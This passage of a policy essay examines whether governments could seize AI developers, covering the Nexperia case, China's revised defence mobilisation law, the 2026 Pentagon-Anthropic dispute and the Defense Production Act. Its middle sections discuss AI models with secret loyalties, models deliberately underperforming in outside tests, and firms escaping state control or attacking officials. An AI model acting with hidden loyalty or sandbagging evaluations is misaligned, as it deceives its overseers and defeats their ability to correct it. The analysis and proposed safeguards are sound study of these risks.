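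The comparison with Nexperia is weakest on retaliation. The Netherlands acted against a Chinese-owned company, and China controlled a stage of production that European industry needed. If Beijing seized DeepSeek, no foreign government would have the same reason to defend the owners. Other countries might respond out of fear of what Beijing would do with the model, but that response is harder to predict. Nexperia is a better guide to what might happen if Singapore seized servers that a Chinese developer was using there, or if a European government took over an American company's data centre.

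Nexperia's product also differs from an AI model because the company has to make and ship new chips every day. A state with a readable copy of a model's weights and enough chips to run it could keep using the current model even if the developer's other sites cut all contact. It would have more trouble producing the next model without the developer's engineers.

### Putting the costs side by side

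The claim that seizure costs too much amounts to a comparison between four quantities. Seizure pays only if

H > L + R + W

where H is the expected harm from leaving the firm alone, L is the output lost because the seized firm works less well, R is the cost of retaliation, and W is the cost of warning other firms that they could be next. H is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. W includes investors who put their money elsewhere, founders who move abroad and companies that hide their best work from officials.

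Suppose L is 80 billion yuan, R is 50 billion and W is 70 billion, all invented figures, for a total cost of 200 billion. If the firm has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster when left alone, seizure is worthwhile only if the disaster would cost more than 2,000 billion yuan.

But the state can also steer the firm through inspections and licences. If these reduce the chance of disaster to 3 per cent, seizure can remove only that remaining risk, and the disaster would have to cost more than about 6,700 for seizure to be worthwhile. If seizure has only an even chance of preventing the disaster, the figure doubles to about 13,300. Both figures leave out the cost of steering, and including it would lower them somewhat. Triolo's argument works in the same way, since good alternatives leave less for seizure to achieve.

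These quantities are hard to estimate for Nexperia. The $1.18 billion in one-off losses is a starting point for L, but it includes write-downs as well as lost business, and the court's measures probably caused some of it. Most of R fell on carmakers and their workers, many of them outside the Netherlands. The Dutch government tried to keep W low by insisting that the order was exceptional and not aimed at other companies, but Wingtech now alleges discrimination against Chinese investors.

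As for H, Karremans believed that Nexperia's wafer production would soon have left Europe if he had done nothing. He described Nexperia as the last company able to make these simple chips there. If he was right, the harm was close to certain and the order may have been worth it despite its consequences. Nexperia is still a European company with European factories, which was what he wanted. The case shows that intervention can quickly cause large losses for people who had no say in the decision. It doesn't show that those losses outweigh the gains, because nobody can check what the chief executive would have done without the order.

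### When a ruling party feels threatened

The comparison assumes that a government weighs costs to the whole country. A ruling party may care much more about staying in power. If its leaders thought an AI company could help remove them from power, they might accept almost any economic loss to stop it, especially since other people would bear most of it.

China's leaders have recently been willing to destroy a lot of value for political reasons, which gives this objection some support. A Carnegie Endowment history of Chinese AI policy describes a crackdown on technology companies between 2020 and 2022. Officials halted the share sale of the payments company Ant Group at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, and opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi just after it listed in the United States. They also devastated the for-profit tutoring industry, which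 had been worth tens of billions of dollars.

China's leaders still gave some weight to costs. According to Carnegie, Beijing tightens control when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels behind. During the crackdown, many in the party believed that China had caught up with the United States in important areas of AI. The economy grew by 8.4 per cent in 2021. Growth then fell to 3.1 per cent in 2022, and ChatGPT's release that November made Chinese AI look backward. Regulators published very strict draft rules for generative AI in April 2023 and softened them by July, after companies and scholars objected.

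Even at the height of the crackdown, officials mostly relied on fines, investigations and blocking share sales, and state bodies took seats on some company boards. This fits Triolo's forecast that Beijing would use such measures before expropriation. The same tools would work on DeepSeek, which is preparing its own share sale in Shanghai. But none of the companies in the crackdown threatened the party's survival, so we can't infer from it what leaders would do if they thought one did.

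A party that puts its survival above everything else gives H a very large value in the inequality. L, R and W then hardly matter, and the decision depends mainly on whether seizure would reduce the danger, which depends on where the danger comes from. If the party fears the company itself, a seizure that ruins the company could still succeed, since stopping the computing may be all the party wants.

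If the party fears that the United States is pulling ahead, it needs the model to keep improving. However much the party is willing to sacrifice, a seizure that drove away DeepSeek's researchers would add to the danger by leaving China further behind. Triolo suggests that an American breakthrough may be the most important of his five conditions. If so, Beijing would feel the strongest pressure to take over its labs just when slowing them down would do China the most harm.

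## The view that a firm far enough ahead could escape seizure

In an essay on the website Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra argues that people will need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as the police need cars because criminals have them. Software developers already depend on it to find and patch flaws quickly enough. Auditors may come to need it against automated fraud, and police against drones that can hunt down anyone. Eventually every country's military could depend entirely on AI for defence.

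This gives a single company power over the state only if it pulls well ahead of its competitors. The leading developers have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years, and their products are fairly interchangeable. Cotra expects that to change if AI takes over much of AI research. Suppose a company is three months ahead when research begins to run ten times faster (both figures are invented). Its competitors are still three months behind, but that gap now equals thirty months of progress at the old pace. The leader's AI might then be too strong for any other system to defend against. Cotra writes that "we might be forced to rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude", referring to Anthropic's models.

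The company could sell its AI to the police and the armed forces, which would then rely on a single supplier whose systems might be loyal to its chief executive. Or it could keep its best systems to itself and use them to develop weapons that threaten the US military.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, describes both dangers in more detail. It is about how a small group, possibly the government's own leaders, could take over a state. But a firm that could overthrow a government could presumably also keep the police out of a data centre. The report assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, hacking and planning strategy, which Forethought considered far beyond the systems of April 2025.

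A government can seize a firm by force only if it knows that it needs to act, its forces carry out the order, and it is willing to accept what the firm might do in return. A firm could escape if any one of these conditions were not met.

### When the police and army run on the firm's AI

A state's forces could fail it in this way only if they depend on the firm's AI for work they can't do otherwise, or can't switch to another supplier in time. The firm must also keep some control over the AI it has supplied. It could keep a way to switch the AI off or change it, or build in what Forethought calls a secret loyalty. An AI with a secret loyalty appears to serve the army that bought it but works for somebody else when it matters.

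Forethought thinks the most likely culprit is a chief executive who has replaced the company's engineers with obedient AI. The executive tells these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him or her, and each generation passes the loyalty on until one of them is running military robots. Tests at the time of purchase might come too late, because disloyal systems inside the company could already have helped the product pass them. If the government then ordered its forces to occupy the firm's data centres, the machines would refuse or change sides. Only part of the army would need to be affected, since a few battalions have been enough for some past coups when they could stop other units from intervening.

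The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic shows how much a military can already depend on one supplier. In February, Claude was the only model available in the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Sources in Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) expected it to take three months or longer to get an equally powerful tool onto those networks. Users quoted in Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026) said it could take a year and a half. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that swapping the model takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer.

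A delay like that is a nuisance, but it wouldn't stop soldiers from entering a building. The Pentagon also had alternatives. A senior official conceded in Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) that competing models were "just behind" for specialised government work, a much smaller gap than the one Cotra has in mind.

There is even less evidence that a supplier can control its models after delivery. A Pentagon memo from March claimed that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) rejected this claim because Anthropic's evidence that it had no such access was undisputed. Once Anthropic has delivered a model, it can't alter it, shut it down or see what the military asks it. Its ban on certain uses is a contract term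 that it has no technical means of enforcing. The model doesn't change on its own, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version before using it.

However, the court's finding rules out only interference after delivery. A secret loyalty would be in the weights from the start and would need no connection to the company. At an appeal hearing in May, one of the judges, Gregory Katsas, was willing to set aside the question of a kill switch but said the government still had a legitimate worry that "the model is unpredictable", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

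Testing offers only limited reassurance that a model has no secret loyalty. Lamerton and Roger gave small test models a hidden loyalty to a politician, and standard outside tests missed it unless the auditors knew whom the model served (*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, 2026). This makes a secret loyalty technically plausible, at least in a narrow form, but it is not evidence that any military model has one. The California court saw no basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its own models.

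Chinese developers do little military work, by Triolo's account, so Beijing's forces probably don't depend on any of them.

### When officials find out too late

A firm could also become too strong to seize before anyone in government realises what it has. For this to happen, its AI must improve very quickly, and the people who know about it must be few or loyal enough to keep quiet.

Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and when Forethought published its report, no rule required them to disclose publicly what those models could do. Those capabilities are hard to keep secret while many researchers need access to the best model. If AI did the research, a handful of executives might be the only people who knew, and a model loyal to them could deliberately do badly in outside tests.

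Forethought accepts that anyone who tried to build a private army today would need many people and a lot of time, and that the authorities would notice and stop it. But it thinks AI could remove this protection by designing the weapons and running the factories, which would leave no workers to alert the police. This is the only route to a coup using military AI in Forethought's report that would work even if the state's own forces had never adopted such AI.

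The forum post *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* treats the problem as a race. Its idea can be written as an inequality. The firm escapes if

G < N + C + D

where G is the time it needs to gain enough power to sustain itself against all opposition, N is the time others take to notice, C is the time they take to coordinate, and D is the time they take to act. Napoleon's France and Nazi Germany did well at first because they moved faster than their enemies could combine, and lost after they slowed down.

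A government dealing with a firm on its own territory has an easier task than Napoleon's enemies had, because it doesn't need to form an alliance. If the firm needs eight months and officials take five to notice, they have three months to agree on a response and carry it out. Whether that is enough depends a lot on the government's mood. After Einstein's letter, the United States took more than two years to begin a full-scale atomic programme. In February 2026, a presidential order that every federal agency stop using Anthropic's products came three days after an ultimatum to the company, though it is much easier to stop buying a product than to raid a data centre.

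The best recent evidence on whether officials would notice a powerful new model is partly reassuring. The US District Court for the Northern District of California records that Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies about its Mythos model before making it available to anyone outside the company. But the government learned of the model early because the company chose to tell it. The channel for early government access set up by the June executive order is also voluntary, so a firm planning to escape the state's control would not use it.

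The post's author thinks Anthropic may be moving towards being able to escape seizure. Its annualised revenue grew from $9 billion to $47 billion in five months, and the author believes it won its disputes with Washington because its technology was indispensable. The second point is now less convincing, because on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude. Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The author also accepts that everyone else combined is still more powerful than Anthropic.

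### When the firm can threaten harm

Even a government that knows about the danger and commands obedient forces might hold back if it feared what the firm would do. The firm would need a way to cause harm that the government couldn't tolerate. It would also have to be able to carry out its threat after a raid began, because an executive under arrest can't give orders. And officials would have to believe that the firm would carry it out.

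In one of Forethought's fictional scenarios, a company automates its own research and then its physical work, earns trillions of dollars, and builds a huge base of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive has the robots make an army of tiny drones that attack key military and government officials. The company in the scenario uses its weapons without first threatening to, but a company with such weapons could also deter the government by threatening to use them.

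Hacking might serve the same purpose. If one company's AI designed most of a country's military robots, the robots might share flaws, and an attacker who found a few of those flaws could disable some of the robots and take over others. A threat to delete the model's weights is much weaker, since it would worry only a government that wanted to use the model.

Nothing like this happened in the Anthropic dispute. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and the company sued when the government imposed its ban. Anthropic did have some bargaining power. The day after the Pentagon formally declared the company a security risk, one of its under-secretaries emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement, and by April some agencies were reportedly starting to use Mythos. But those officials wanted something Anthropic was selling. A government in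 that position may be reluctant to ruin a company without being afraid to send in the police.

### How far the need for power, parts and staff protects the state

The strongest reply to all this comes from the territorial view, which holds that the firm's advantage depends on machines whose electricity, cooling, spare parts and staff the state can reach. However good a model is at strategy, it can't plan on a computer that is switched off. I see no good answer to this reply if the firm's power is confined to its own data centres and officials already know about the danger.

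Shutting down the firm's data centres works less well if the armed forces already use its AI. A secretly loyal copy on a military computer would keep running on the military's electricity, so the government would have to switch off its own equipment. Forethought therefore suggests giving autonomous weapons a remote off-switch that humans control and that doesn't depend on the AI behaving correctly. If the armed forces were instead using a model that runs in the firm's data centres, cutting the power would stop both the firm's AI and theirs.

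The reply also doesn't help a government that hasn't noticed the danger. Satellite images can show that a cooling tower is running, but not what the model inside the building can do.

Robots would weaken the reply further. They could replace the technicians, so arresting the staff would no longer stop the site, and armed robots could guard a substation. They would still need electricity and replacement parts, and a firm that depended on outside suppliers for either would probably lose a long siege. But the firm might win before its machines ran down. Drones that were already charged and carried their own computers could keep flying after the data centre lost power, and Forethought's fictional company wins by striking a small number of officials.

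Before the firm gets that far, though, it has to build a huge industrial base of factories and robots in Forethought's scenario. A government would have a good chance of seeing this but might take it for ordinary business. Forethought wants officials to judge a factory by what it could make rather than its intended use, so a plant that could quickly switch from delivery drones to armed ones would get close oversight. If the government waits until the weapons exist, its control of the grid may no longer be enough to stop the firm.

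### The rules Cotra proposes

One way to stop a company from getting so far ahead would be to keep several companies at the same level. Cotra points out that this would be hard to arrange, and that a closer race would leave developers less time to make their systems safe. She is more interested in two rules:

- A company must offer for sale any model that it uses internally.
- A company must train its models to obey the law and not the company, with internal controls that make it hard for the chief executive or anyone else to secretly train them otherwise.

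The sales rule would mainly prevent surprise. Officials could buy the company's best model and see what it can do, and competitors and other customers would have it too. But a model that could design new weapons would also be on sale to everyone. Forethought's report proposes keeping military capabilities away from the public and having several government bodies oversee them. That seems safer to me, provided that no single official gets exclusive access, which is another danger the report describes.

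The rule about obeying the law is meant to address whom a model is loyal to. A model that followed it wouldn't help a chief executive resist a lawful seizure. But it can be unclear what is lawful. In August 2026 the California court found the government's measures against Anthropic illegal, and a month later the appeals court in Washington upheld a related measure under a different statute. A model in military use would have had trouble knowing which orders about Anthropic to follow. In China, where the party stands above the courts, a model trained to obey the law would in practice be close to one trained to obey the government, which would suit the government but do little to protect anyone else.

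Cotra says a third party would have to check that companies were following either rule. To check the rule on loyalty, inspectors would need to see much more than the finished model. Lamerton and Roger could pick out the suspicious examples in the training data even when these made up a small share of it, though less precisely as the share fell. Forethought would give auditors the training data, the model's internals and ideally the code and its full editing history. Companies guard all of this closely, so a government would probably have to require access by law or as a condition of its contracts.

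## Whether Chinese law already permits a takeover

Since 2010, China's National Defense Mobilization Law has let the state requisition private property in a crisis. The national legislature passed a revised version on 28 August 2026, which took effect on 1 October. The law clearly covers an AI developer's buildings and machines. It is less clear whether it covers model weights, or whether the government could use it against a company whose only offence is disobeying the government.

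The wording of the National Defence Mobilisation Law changed during 2026, so it matters which version is cited. The People's Daily printed the final text as *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026). The draft that officials published for comment in April is available from NPC Observer as *中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)* (2026). The draft has 80 articles, while the final law has 82 according to China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026), so many article numbers changed.

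### How a mobilisation begins

Article 2 of the final law defines mobilisation as turning economic and social strength into defence strength and switching quickly between peace and war. Under Article 13, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which legislates between the congress's annual sessions, decides whether to mobilise all or part of the country. It can do so when there is a threat to China's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security or development interests. The president then issues the mobilisation order. The State Council, China's cabinet, and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, propose mobilisation to the committee and carry out its decision.

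These two bodies can act before the vote if the threat is direct and needs an immediate response. Article 14 lets them take any of the law's measures that the emergency requires, as long as they report to the Standing Committee at the same time. It sets no deadline for the committee to approve or reject what they have done. The state could therefore take over a data centre before any legislator had voted on it.

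The new law gives the party a larger role in mobilisation. Under the 2010 law (潮州市人民政府, *中华人民共和国国防动员法*), the State Council and the Central Military Commission jointly led mobilisation work. Article 17 of the new law puts a national mobilisation commission under the "centralised and unified leadership" of the party centre, and each local commission under the party committee at its own level. *Nowelizacja Ustawy o mobilizacji obronnej ChRL* (2026), from the Polish research institute OSW, concludes that this removes state bodies from the decision in practice. The Standing Committee still formally votes, but it's hard to imagine it voting against the party leadership on a matter of war.

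Before any mobilisation, the national commission prepares an overall plan, ministries plan for their own sectors, and provinces plan for their own territory. Officials also survey what they could mobilise, and the companies they ask must answer truthfully and completely. Once a mobilisation has begun, the mobilisation offices can collect any information the ordinary survey did not produce. If a survey covered AI chips, officials would know in advance which companies had them and in which buildings.

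### From an order to a data centre

Under the April draft, a military unit, the armed police or the militia first says what it needs. If the state's reserves can't meet the need in time, a government at county level or above, rather than the soldiers themselves, issues the requisition. It records what it has taken and gives the owner a certificate. Alibaba has a data centre in Zhangbei County, so the county government could in principle issue a requisition for the company's machines there.

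The draft exempts homes, household necessities and the essentials of places such as nurseries and care homes, but not data centres. It also applies to property that an organisation owns *or uses*, which matters because many AI developers rent their chips. Officials wouldn't have to work out whether a cluster belonged to the developer or the cloud company before taking it.

The government must return the property promptly once the state has finished with it. If the army has altered it, the government must first restore its original function. The government also owes "fair and reasonable" compensation for anything lost or beyond repair, and for direct economic losses. A cloud company could presumably claim for destroyed servers. It would find it harder to claim for customers who left, or for falling behind a rival while the state held its chips, since these are not obviously direct losses.

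The final law seems to keep these rules. In November a district mobilisation office in Nanjing began giving talks on the law to local officials, business managers and volunteers. The office's explanation, reported in 紫牛新闻's *国防动员人人有责 南京市鼓楼区开展专题解读* (2026), includes the same condition about reserves, the same exemptions, and the same duties to issue a certificate, return the property and pay compensation.

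An owner who refuses a requisition gets an order to comply by a deadline. Under the April draft, the government can then force the owner to comply, and it can also fine a company. Serious cases can be criminal, and China's Criminal Law already provides for up to three years in prison for refusing a military requisition in wartime. Onlinekhabar's *China’s new defence law allows mobilisation of civilian resources during war* reports that the final law also has fines and penalties for refusal and deliberate delay. The draft contains no procedure for challenging a requisition before it happens, and it allows court cases to be suspended if mobilisation prevents them from going ahead.

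The draft also provides for disciplinary action against officials who requisition property without recording it or issuing a certificate, badly damage it through improper use, or fail to return it or pay.

### What the word "expropriation" adds

The chapter on civilian property was about requisition and compensation in both the 2010 law and the April draft. In the final law, its title is "expropriation, requisition and compensation". According to a Taiwanese news report, 愛傳媒's *大陸國防動員法16年來首次大修 增加以黨領軍、習近平強軍思想、平戰轉換條文* (2026), the Chinese terms differ in the same way as the English ones, so only expropriation makes the state the owner.

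If the state requisitioned Alibaba's chips, it would therefore have to return them when the need ended, whereas expropriation would let it give them permanently to a state telecom company.

The duty to return requisitioned property protects the owner of a warehouse more than the owner of AI hardware. A chip returned after three years would have lost much of its value because better ones would have appeared. The duty does even less to protect model weights, since officials could copy a drive on the first day and return it on the second, meeting the duty while keeping the model.

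China's National Defense Law, as revised in 2020, already allowed expropriation and requisition for mobilisation, and listed threats to development interests among the grounds for mobilising. The August revision brings the more detailed law into line with those provisions.

The added word also does not clearly allow Beijing to take over a company as a going concern. The April draft defines civilian resources as facilities, equipment, premises and other materials, which do not include shares or board seats. The state could therefore own every server at Zhangbei without owning any of Alibaba. To run the business, it would need either some other legal power or the cooperation of Alibaba's managers.

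Kwiatkowski's *China's New Mobilisation Law Learns From Russia* describes how Moscow took control of the Russian subsidiaries of Danone and Carlsberg in 2023, when the two companies were trying to leave the country. The state put the subsidiaries under "temporary management", while the foreign parents remained the owners on paper. Kwiatkowski advises foreign companies in China to reduce their exposure before a mobilisation order, because afterwards it will be too late. The same reasoning would apply to a Chinese developer that was thinking of moving machines or staff abroad.

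### Whether the law covers model weights

Servers and storage drives are equipment, so a requisition can cover them. The weights on them are harder to classify. The last item in the April draft's definition, "other materials", translates *wuzi* (物资), which normally means physical goods and supplies. China's Civil Code also supports a physical reading, since its rules on expropriation and requisition are about movable and immovable property, while a separate article leaves the protection of data to other laws. A lawyer for the developer could reasonably argue that the state had requisitioned the drive but not the model.

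The argument might not help much. If the drive is unencrypted, officials holding it can read the file whatever its legal status. If it's encrypted, they need the key, and the draft's articles on requisition don't explicitly require anyone to hand it over. An official could call withholding the key a refusal to cooperate, but that would be an interpretation.

The final law deals with data and software elsewhere. Article 7 sets up a system of data services for mobilisation and allows the state to collect and use data "closely related" to it, "in accordance with law". The April draft provided only for the data services, so the power to collect and use data was added between then and the final vote. That power might cover the weights of a model that the armed forces wanted, though "in accordance with law" suggests that officials would also need a more specific rule.

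Articles 47 and 49 are more concrete but cover fewer companies. Organisations with a task in military research, production or repair must stockpile the equipment, technology, data and software it requires. Once the state has decided to mobilise, their suppliers must meet these needs before those of other customers. Jamestown Foundation's *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization* describes the draft's technology provisions as a way to make civilian infrastructure a base the armed forces can rely on.

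If a shipyard building naval vessels used DeepSeek's model for design work, DeepSeek might have to serve the shipyard before its other customers in a mobilisation. It could answer the shipyard's requests from its own data centre without giving anyone the weights. Triolo finds little military work at Chinese labs, so these duties may rarely apply to the leading developers at present.

Chinese experts read the law more broadly than its wording requires. *专家解读新修订的国防动员法* (佟, 2026), an interview for a Chinese military newspaper, quotes Li Weihai, head of the national security school at China University of Political Science and Law. Li says mobilisation now covers data, network protection and the scheduling of computing power as well as people, goods and money. Another interviewee, Xu Kui of the National Defence University, counts AI among the "emerging fields" in which Article 8 directs the state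 to build up mobilisation forces. The April draft does not contain the Chinese words for "computing power" or "artificial intelligence". But officials applying a vague article will probably pay more attention to experts like these than to a developer's lawyers.

The April draft would also let the state call up the developer's staff. Men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 can be called up for "national defence service", and the age limits don't apply to people with special technical skills. They must obey orders and keep secrets, and their employer keeps paying them. The service covers support for military operations, relief from war damage and help in keeping order. Running a model for the army would easily qualify, so a government that wants the model kept running would find a call-up more useful than a requisition. Training a better commercial model would be much harder to justify as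 national defence service.

### Whether a disobedient company counts as a threat

The only new ground for mobilisation is "development interests". Unity and security were already in the 2010 law, although the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Beijing Is Preparing a Legal Framework for Mobilizing Resources* (2026) presents all three as additions.

That phrase is still very elastic. *让安全与发展实现双向赋能* (张, 2026), an article in the armed forces' main newspaper, lists supply chains, energy routes and communication networks among the interests that now spread well beyond China's borders, and calls AI an important carrier of development interests. 张, who works at the National Defence University, also describes data and computing power as new kinds of mobilisation resource. On this account, an American attempt to cripple China's AI industry could be grounds for mobilising, and the industry's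 own chips would be among the resources to mobilise.

Treating a Chinese company as the threat is a further step, and the best legal argument for it rests on the word "security". China's National Security Law of 2015 defines national security as the absence of danger to a list of interests, starting with the state's political power. The definition covers threats from inside the country as well as outside. If the party's leaders thought a developer could help to remove them, they could reasonably call that a threat to security under this definition.

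Mobilisation powers would be a poor fit for a developer that merely refused to delay a release or to let officials test a model. Mobilisation is meant to convert economic strength into military strength, and closing down one company would not do that. The condition that reserves must have run short also makes little sense in such a case. Beijing would also have to announce, or at least report to its legislature, that it was mobilising for national defence. That would alarm investors and neighbouring governments over a dispute that a regulator could have settled.

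A more likely sequence starts with a crisis unrelated to the company. Suppose China mobilises over Taiwan, officials ask a developer for half its chips, and the developer refuses. Officials would not need to show that the company threatens the state, because the war is the threat and refusing the request is a punishable offence.

### Powers that need no mobilisation

Chinese officials could use several other laws to take a developer's property in peacetime. The constitution allows the state to expropriate or requisition citizens' private property in the public interest, according to law and with compensation. The Civil Code extends this to the property of organisations and lets the authorities requisition movable and immovable property for urgent needs such as disaster relief or epidemic control. They must return it after use and pay for any damage.

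The Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, lets governments at county level and above requisition equipment, facilities and premises in an emergency. Its definition of an emergency includes serious "social security incidents" as well as floods and epidemics. During a social security incident, a government can also take control of buildings, equipment and the electricity supply in a particular area. If a model had caused panic or unrest, these powers would probably be the quickest lawful way to shut down the machines running it. They are much less suited to taking the model for the state's own use, because they last only as long as the emergency.

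The April draft of the mobilisation law would also let the armed forces obtain civilian property they need for exercises or training without a mobilisation, under separate rules made by the State Council and the Central Military Commission.

The security laws are a better way to obtain weights than any of these. The Data Security Law of 2021 defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form, which includes a file of weights. After a strict approval process, police and state security agencies can demand data to protect national security or investigate a crime, and the organisation that has the data must cooperate. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give the same agencies technical support. The Counterterrorism Law requires telecom and internet companies to help with decryption, but only to prevent or investigate terrorism. Under the National Intelligence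 Law, intelligence agencies can demand assistance from any organisation and can requisition vehicles, communication equipment, premises and buildings.

None of these laws transfers ownership of a model, but a state that has made a readable copy has little need to own the original. The legal basis for using that copy is weaker, because a power to obtain data for an investigation does not obviously include a power to run somebody's commercial model for years. An agency that did so would be relying on nobody being able to stop it.

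Police investigating a crime can seize anything that may prove guilt or innocence. Under the rules for electronic evidence, they must seal and take the original storage device where possible, and otherwise copy the data. They could remove a developer's drives this way within hours of opening a case. They must return anything that proves unrelated to the case, and the Criminal Procedure Law forbids anyone to put seized property to their own use. A criminal case would therefore be an effective way to stop a company or frighten its managers, but using one to acquire its model would be legally awkward.

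China's Insurance Law lets the insurance regulator take over an insurer that is in serious financial trouble. The regulator used this power on 23 February 2018 to take control of Anbang, a private insurer, on the same day that prosecutors announced fraud charges against its chairman, Wu Xiaohui. It ran Anbang for two years, and a state-run insurance fund became the main shareholder. No comparable law exists for AI developers. Beijing could pass one, and the Anbang case suggests that it would be able to use it, but for now a regulator that wanted to run DeepSeek would need the consent of the company's managers and shareholders.

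### How others read the revised law

In *China Taiwan Update September 4 2026* (2026), the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, treats the revision as preparation for a conflict and expects it to improve Beijing's ability to use civilian resources in a war or a confrontation short of war. The institute focuses on ships for an invasion of Taiwan but also mentions China's civilian AI and drone industries. An official quoted in Taipei Times' *China revises mobilization law for ‘national unification’* (2026) also links the law to what Xi Jinping calls the "historic mission of national unification".

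Chinese state media reject this. The Global Times editorial *China strengthens national defense mobilization* (2026) calls the law defensive and routine, and compares it to America's Defense Production Act. It says that none of the 82 articles mentions a particular country or region, and that having the legal capacity to mobilise is "an entirely different matter" from deciding to do so.

That last point is correct, and OSW partly agrees with it. OSW sees no sign that the revision is part of a plan to attack in the near future, and no radical change in how mobilisation works, but it sees a long effort to prepare for a possible conflict with the United States. The power to use private property in situations short of war is also older than the revision. In testimony to an American congressional commission, *China's National Defense Mobilization System*, Thorne (2024) described a system that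 already covered emergencies other than war and let the authorities requisition privately owned resources. Judging by the text of the law, the Institute for the Study of War is right about what Beijing can now do, but it bases its reading of Beijing's intentions on things outside that text.

Samantha Hoffman, who studies how the Chinese Communist Party thinks about state security, is less interested in the difference between wartime and peacetime powers. She starts from the view that security in Chinese law means first of all the security of the party's rule, and that companies and citizens have a permanent duty to support it. If she is right, asking which article applies to a developer is partly the wrong question, because the party will interpret whichever one it chooses. The two narrower readings both assume that the wording of a trigger matters a good deal. Hoffman's view is probably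 the safer guide for a company in direct conflict with the party's leaders, but it understates how much the wording matters in everyday dealings between companies and lower-ranking officials.

### What law still does when courts answer to the party

A Chinese developer could not expect a judge to stop a seizure that the party's leaders had ordered. Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis* says that the courts are not meaningfully independent of the party and that the legislature routinely approves the party's priorities. If Beijing lacked a legal power it wanted, it could get the Standing Committee to create it. Thompson's argument about "the ones with guns" therefore applies more strongly in China than in America, because the law is less of an obstacle there.

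But Domino Theory also notes that Beijing often uses national laws to codify and tidy up what local governments are already doing. That effort would be wasted if the laws had no effect, and they do affect officials. A seizure at Zhangbei or Horinger would need a county government, the local police, a power company and perhaps a garrison to act together, and each would have to know whose instructions to follow. The mobilisation law sets this out. Beijing issues the order, the military states its needs, the civilian government signs, and the local party committee directs the local commission.

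Under China's Legislation Law, only a national statute can provide for expropriating or requisitioning property that the state doesn't own. A city can't create this power for itself, so its order to hand over chips isn't valid unless a national statute authorises it.

Local governments have tried similar things. In February 2020, early in the Covid epidemic, the city of Dali in Yunnan province requisitioned a shipment of surgical masks in transit to the city of Chongqing. Dali's officials said they were using emergency powers, but their superiors disagreed, told them to return the masks and punished several of those responsible. Masks were desperately scarce everywhere, and both cities needed the shipment. Dali had physical control of it, but only a higher authority could decide which city should get it.

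AI chips could cause the same kind of quarrel. Suppose Inner Mongolia's officials took over a cluster that a company in Hangzhou was renting, while a ministry in Beijing was counting on that company for a military project. The company probably couldn't win in court, but it could show the ministry that the local government had no mobilisation order and had issued no certificate. The ministry would then have a simple reason to make the local officials back down. The law would protect the company in that case because the ministry was more powerful than the local government and wanted the company to keep using the cluster.

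## What happened when Washington threatened and ordered an AI company

In 2026 the US government twice tried to make Anthropic do something it had refused to do. In February the Pentagon wanted the company to drop its last limits on military use of Claude. In June the Commerce Department wanted it to keep foreigners away from its two newest models. Officials used no force either time. The first attempt didn't change Anthropic's terms and is still in court, while the second got results within hours. Anthropic could also ask a judge to overrule the government, which would be nearly pointless for a Chinese developer in conflict with the party's leaders.

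### The Pentagon's ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon has had its own versions, called Claude Gov, since March 2025. The terms of use always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, while discussing a new military AI platform, officials told Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two, because it thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law hadn't caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible.

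Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's contractors and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the supply-chain label implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security, while using the Act implies that it is essential.

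Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3.47 pm the next day, before the deadline had passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those that relied on it. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth chose to punish the company rather than compel it, announcing the supply-chain label and telling military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic.

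### What the Defense Production Act can compel

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, and has to keep renewing it. The extension in force when Hegseth made his threat ran only to September 2026. The day after the threat, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) that what the Act allows depends on which of several things the government demands.

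The easiest demand for the government to make is that a company fill defence orders before anyone else's. The president has the power to require this, and the government uses it routinely, including for software. Under such an order, Anthropic would have to fill the Pentagon's requests first, but with the same product that other customers get. That would have been little use to Hegseth, who already had Claude and wanted different terms.

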